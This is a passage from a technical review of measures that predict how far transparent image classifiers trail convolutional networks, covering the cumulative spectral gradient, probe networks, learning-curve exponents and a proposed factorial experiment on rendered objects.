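4. Form the Laplacian matrix L = D − W, where W contains the similarities and D has the sum of each row of W on its diagonal. Sort its eigenvalues as λ₀ ≤ λ₁ ≤ … ≤ λ_{K−1} for K classes.
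5. Divide each step λᵢ₊₁ − λᵢ by K − i, replace each result with the largest so far, and add them all up.

With two classes, the eigenvalues are 0 and 2w, so the CSG is w. If K classes all overlapped completely, the CSG would be K − 1, which is 9 for ten classes and 99 for a hundred. Scores for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are therefore not directly comparable, and Branchaud-Charron and colleagues leave comparisons between datasets with different numbers of classes to future work.

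The CSG is 0.11 for MNIST, 1.00 for CIFAR-10 and 3.07 for STL-10, with no value reported for ImageNet. Over the six datasets, the CSG has a correlation of 0.97 with AlexNet's error rate, much higher than any of the older measures, and −0.30 with the rough nearest-neighbour gap. With only six datasets, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the CSG clearly predicts difficulty here but shows no reliable relationship with the gap.

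The autoencoder probably explains much of this. It removes some of the differences that a pixel-level classifier can't handle, so the CSG measures the overlap that remains for a network to handle. When the CSG is computed on raw pixels instead, it rises from 1.00 to 3.58 for CIFAR-10 and from 1.15 to 3.89 for SVHN, the two datasets with large gaps. It hardly changes for MNIST, notMNIST and STL-10, where the gaps are small. A large difference between the two scores might therefore signal a large gap. CompCars is an exception, since its score rises from 2.93 to 6.70 with almost no gap. The pattern also needs a new test because it was found after the fact in six datasets.

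*Evaluating Cumulative Spectral Gradient as a Complexity Measure* (Gul, Naim and Bhat, 2025) later tested the CSG on knowledge graphs instead of images. These graphs store facts such as "Paris, capital of, France", and the task was to predict the last item, with each possible answer as a class. The score rose steadily with the number of neighbours used in step 2, so scores are comparable only if they use the same number. Branchaud-Charron and colleagues had found that this number hardly affected the score's correlation with AlexNet's errors, but they tried only 1 to 11 neighbours.

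Gul and colleagues also report "no meaningful correlation" between the CSG and model performance, although their average correlation of −0.644 is fairly strong and in the expected direction. However, it comes from only five datasets, and they used a simpler formula, the largest eigenvalue minus the smallest, so the result is weak evidence against the original measure. *Dataset Complexity Assessment Based on Cumulative Maximum Scaled Area Under Laplacian Spectrum* (2022) proposes another measure based on the same eigenvalues and reports better results on six datasets.

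### Small networks as probes

Another way to predict a large network's accuracy is to train a small one. Scheidegger, Istrate and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Image Dataset Classification Difficulty Estimation for Predicting Deep-Learning Accuracy*, call the small one a probe net. Their regular version has three convolutional layers, with 8, 16 and 32 filters, and about 11,000 weights for ten classes. They compared ten probe designs with ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on 13 datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but not ImageNet. They published the accuracies only as plots.

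Every design predicted ResNet-20's accuracy well, with an R² (the share of the variation between datasets that a straight-line fit explains) above 0.88. The regular probe reached an R² of around 0.95 after about five passes over the training data.

Measures based on distances between images did much worse. One of them, the silhouette score, compares an image's average distance to its own class, a, with its average distance to the closest other class, b. The score is 1 − a/b if a is smaller and b/a − 1 otherwise. Its best version had an R² of 0.31, as did the best measure based on clustering.

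A small convolutional network and a large one share built-in assumptions about images, which helps explain the close match. A probe's accuracy alone does not predict the gap, because a dataset that suits convolutional networks may or may not suit templates. But linear classifiers take little compute to train, so a researcher could measure the transparent classifier's accuracy directly, use a probe to estimate the reference model's, and take the difference as a prediction of the gap.

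No one seems to have tested this. It would probably work best for large gaps, like those on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, because on MNIST an error of a few points in the predicted accuracy could be as large as the gap itself.

### How quickly errors fall with more data

As the number of training images n grows, a classifier's error often falls roughly in proportion to n^(−β), so a larger β means the error falls faster as data is added. *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (Spigler, Geiger and Wyart, 2019) measured β for classifiers that compare images by pixel distance. β was about 0.4 for telling odd MNIST digits from even ones and about 0.1 for telling one group of five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five.

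Error falls as n^(-β), where n is the number of training images, so halving it takes 2^(1/β) times as many images. That is about 6 times as many on MNIST and 1,024 times as many on CIFAR-10. Two kernels gave nearly the same exponents, so β seems to depend more on the images and labels than on the kernel.

Spigler and colleagues connect β to how slowly the distance to the nearest stored image shrinks as the dataset grows. With n stored images in d dimensions, the typical distance shrinks as n^(−1/d). They estimate an effective d of about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10, so halving the distance takes about 33,000 times as many images for MNIST and 34 billion times as many for CIFAR-10.

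A convolutional network improves faster than a kernel method as training data grows on photographs. When Branchaud-Charron and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 from 5,000 to 500 training images per class, AlexNet's error rate rose from 18% to 42%. This corresponds to a β of about 0.37, and intermediate sizes fit the same curve. A tenfold increase in data would remove 57% of AlexNet's errors, compared with 21% for a kernel method with a β of 0.1. The tasks differ, with ten labels for AlexNet and two for the kernel method, so the comparison is only approximate.

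The difference between the two exponents may predict the gap better than either exponent alone. It would also explain why STL-10 and CompCars have almost no gap, since AlexNet improves faster with more training data and these datasets have little of it. But a kernel exponent is available for only two of the datasets in these comparisons. For ImageNet, Spigler and colleagues quote exponents of 0.3 to 0.5, but those are for deep networks.

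The next table sets the published values beside the linear classifier's gap.

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's ratio, raw pixels | 0.735 | 0.244 | 0.005 | Not published |
| Intrinsic dimension | 7–13 | 13–26 | 9–19 | 26–43 |
| Cumulative spectral gradient | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.15 | Not published |
| Kernel exponent β | 0.4 | 0.1 | Not published | Not published |
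| Linear classifier's gap (points) | 7.5 | 52.2 | 72.6 | Unknown |

Every measure separates MNIST from CIFAR-10 in the expected direction, so that comparison cannot tell a good predictor from a bad one.

### A larger test from 2026

The closest attempt to predict differences between classifiers is by Nabizadeh Shahre Babak, Koohestani and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning for Classifier Selection in Image Datasets*. They calculated 58 measures, including the CSG and the number of classes, for 56 image datasets. They then trained models on 40 of the datasets to predict the accuracy of 15 classifiers on the other 16.

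The average prediction error was 2.4 points for nearest neighbours, 5.2 for logistic regression and 13.3 for a five-layer MLP. The predicted gap between logistic regression and the MLP could therefore easily be wrong by ten points. When the team ranked all 15 classifiers, the ranking was right only 40% to 50% of the time, but this rose to over 86% after they grouped classifiers with similar results.

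The study provides little evidence about transparent pixel-level classifiers, because its 15 classifiers received features that a neural network had learned, and none of them was a convolutional network. The average prediction error for random forests was only 0.02 points, so the forests must have scored almost the same on 16 very different datasets. This could happen if the study measured accuracy on the training images, since forests often fit those almost perfectly.

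### Why benchmarks cannot rank the causes

From MNIST to ImageNet, images get larger, classes more numerous, backgrounds busier and objects more varied. Any of these properties alone would correctly predict that the gap is larger on photographs.

The linear classifier's gap grows by 44.7 points from MNIST to CIFAR-10. Clutter might account for 40 points of this and within-class variation for 4.7, or the other way round. Both splits fit the two datasets perfectly, because clutter and variation increase together.

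The main accuracy table has an exact linear gap for only four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. A simple model with a baseline and four effects would have five unknowns and only four results to fit. All four datasets have ten classes, so they cannot show how class count affects the gap. Training-set size, colour and reversed contrast add further unknowns.

Datasets with many classes usually also have cluttered backgrounds and varied objects, because people tend to collect them from photographs on the web. More benchmarks of this kind would not help much in identifying which property best predicts the gap. It would be more useful to have datasets that separate these properties, such as a thousand kinds of object on blank backgrounds, or ten objects with fixed appearance and pose in front of busy streets, but these are rare.

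### What the one-factor experiments allow

Experiments that change one property at a time avoid most of this problem. The next table collects the clearest comparisons.

| Property changed | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) | Classifiers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of rendered objects, narrow to wide | 0 | Probably over 50 | Linear and pretrained convolutional networks |
| Digits, blank background to photograph patches | −0.1 | 6.3 | Kernel SVM and deep belief network |
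| Toys, plain to cluttered background | 5.6 | 35.5 | Kernel SVM and convolutional network |
| House numbers, 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 pixels | 71.8 | 72.6 | Linear and ResNet-18 |
| Telugu characters, 100 to 400 classes | 14.2 | 27.5 | Logistic regression and convolutional network |

Resolution has the smallest effect. The eight points that ResNet-18 gained from enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs mostly reflect a network designed for larger images.

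Viewing variation can create a large gap where there was none. Clutter can considerably widen a small gap, although the toy experiment also changed several other things. Extra classes can nearly double an existing gap, but they don't contribute to the increase from MNIST to CIFAR-10.

The table does not show whether viewing variation matters more than clutter. The experiment on views used pretrained networks, which probably widened its gap, while the clutter experiments used kernel SVMs, and a linear template might have fallen further behind. There is also no obvious way to decide how much rotation is equivalent to a given amount of clutter.

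These effects also depend on each other, as the results for rotated digits on photograph patches showed, so their ranking might change with the starting point. The evidence supports ranking resolution as the smallest cause of the gap's increase from digits to small photographs, but it is not enough to tell whether viewing variation or clutter contributes more.

### An experiment that could settle the ranking

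A factorial experiment would test every combination of the properties. *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) is a partial precedent. It graded generated images by attributes such as size, viewpoint and texture at three levels of difficulty. Every network was less accurate on the hard images than on the easy ones, but the study compared only deep models, so it does not measure the gap.

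One possible design uses rendered three-dimensional objects and five properties with two levels each.

| Property | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| View | Centred, with one size, pose and light | Position, size, pose and light vary |
| Individual shape | One model per class | 20 models per class for training and 20 others for testing |
| Background | Blank | Photographs chosen without regard to class |
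| Resolution | 16 × 16 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels |
| Number of classes | 10 | 50 |

This gives 2⁵ = 32 datasets and needs about 2,000 three-dimensional models. On each dataset, researchers would train a linear classifier, a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a flat logic-gate network, a patch dictionary with a linear classifier, an MLP and a convolutional network. Training each one three times per dataset would take 672 runs, all on small images.

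Several details would affect the answer:

- The ten classes should be a new random draw from the fifty in each repeat, so that the smaller sets are not easier because of the classes chosen.
- With 1,000 training images per class, the 50-class datasets have five times as many images in total. Repeating them with 200 images per class would show whether this matters.
- Every model should train from scratch on the same images and get the same amount of tuning. The convolutional network's design should suit each image size.
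- The high levels should match the range found in real photographs. Otherwise a property could come first in the ranking only because the researchers varied it more.

The effect of a property is the average gap over the 16 datasets at its high level minus the average over the 16 at its low level. With only two properties, and made-up gaps, the calculation looks like this:

| | Fixed view | Varied view |
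|---|---|---|
| Blank background | 2 points | 30 points |
| Photographs behind the object | 10 points | 60 points |

Clutter adds 8 points when the view is fixed and 30 when it varies, for an average effect of 19. Varying the view adds 28 points on a blank background and 50 on a cluttered one, for an average of 39. View would therefore rank above clutter in this example, but each factor has a larger effect when the other is present. An experiment that starts from plain digits and changes only one factor at a time could not detect this interaction.

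If one property ranked first for most of the transparent classifiers, whether the gap was measured in percentage points or log-odds, that would be good evidence that it is the main cause. The ranking could also depend on the classifier, since a template and a decision tree, for example, may respond very differently to clutter, and then no single ranking would hold for all of them.

The same 32 datasets would also allow a proper test of the difficulty measures. Researchers could calculate Fisher's ratio, the intrinsic dimension, the CSG, a probe network's accuracy and the kernel exponent for each dataset, then check which measure best predicts the gap on datasets left out of the fit.
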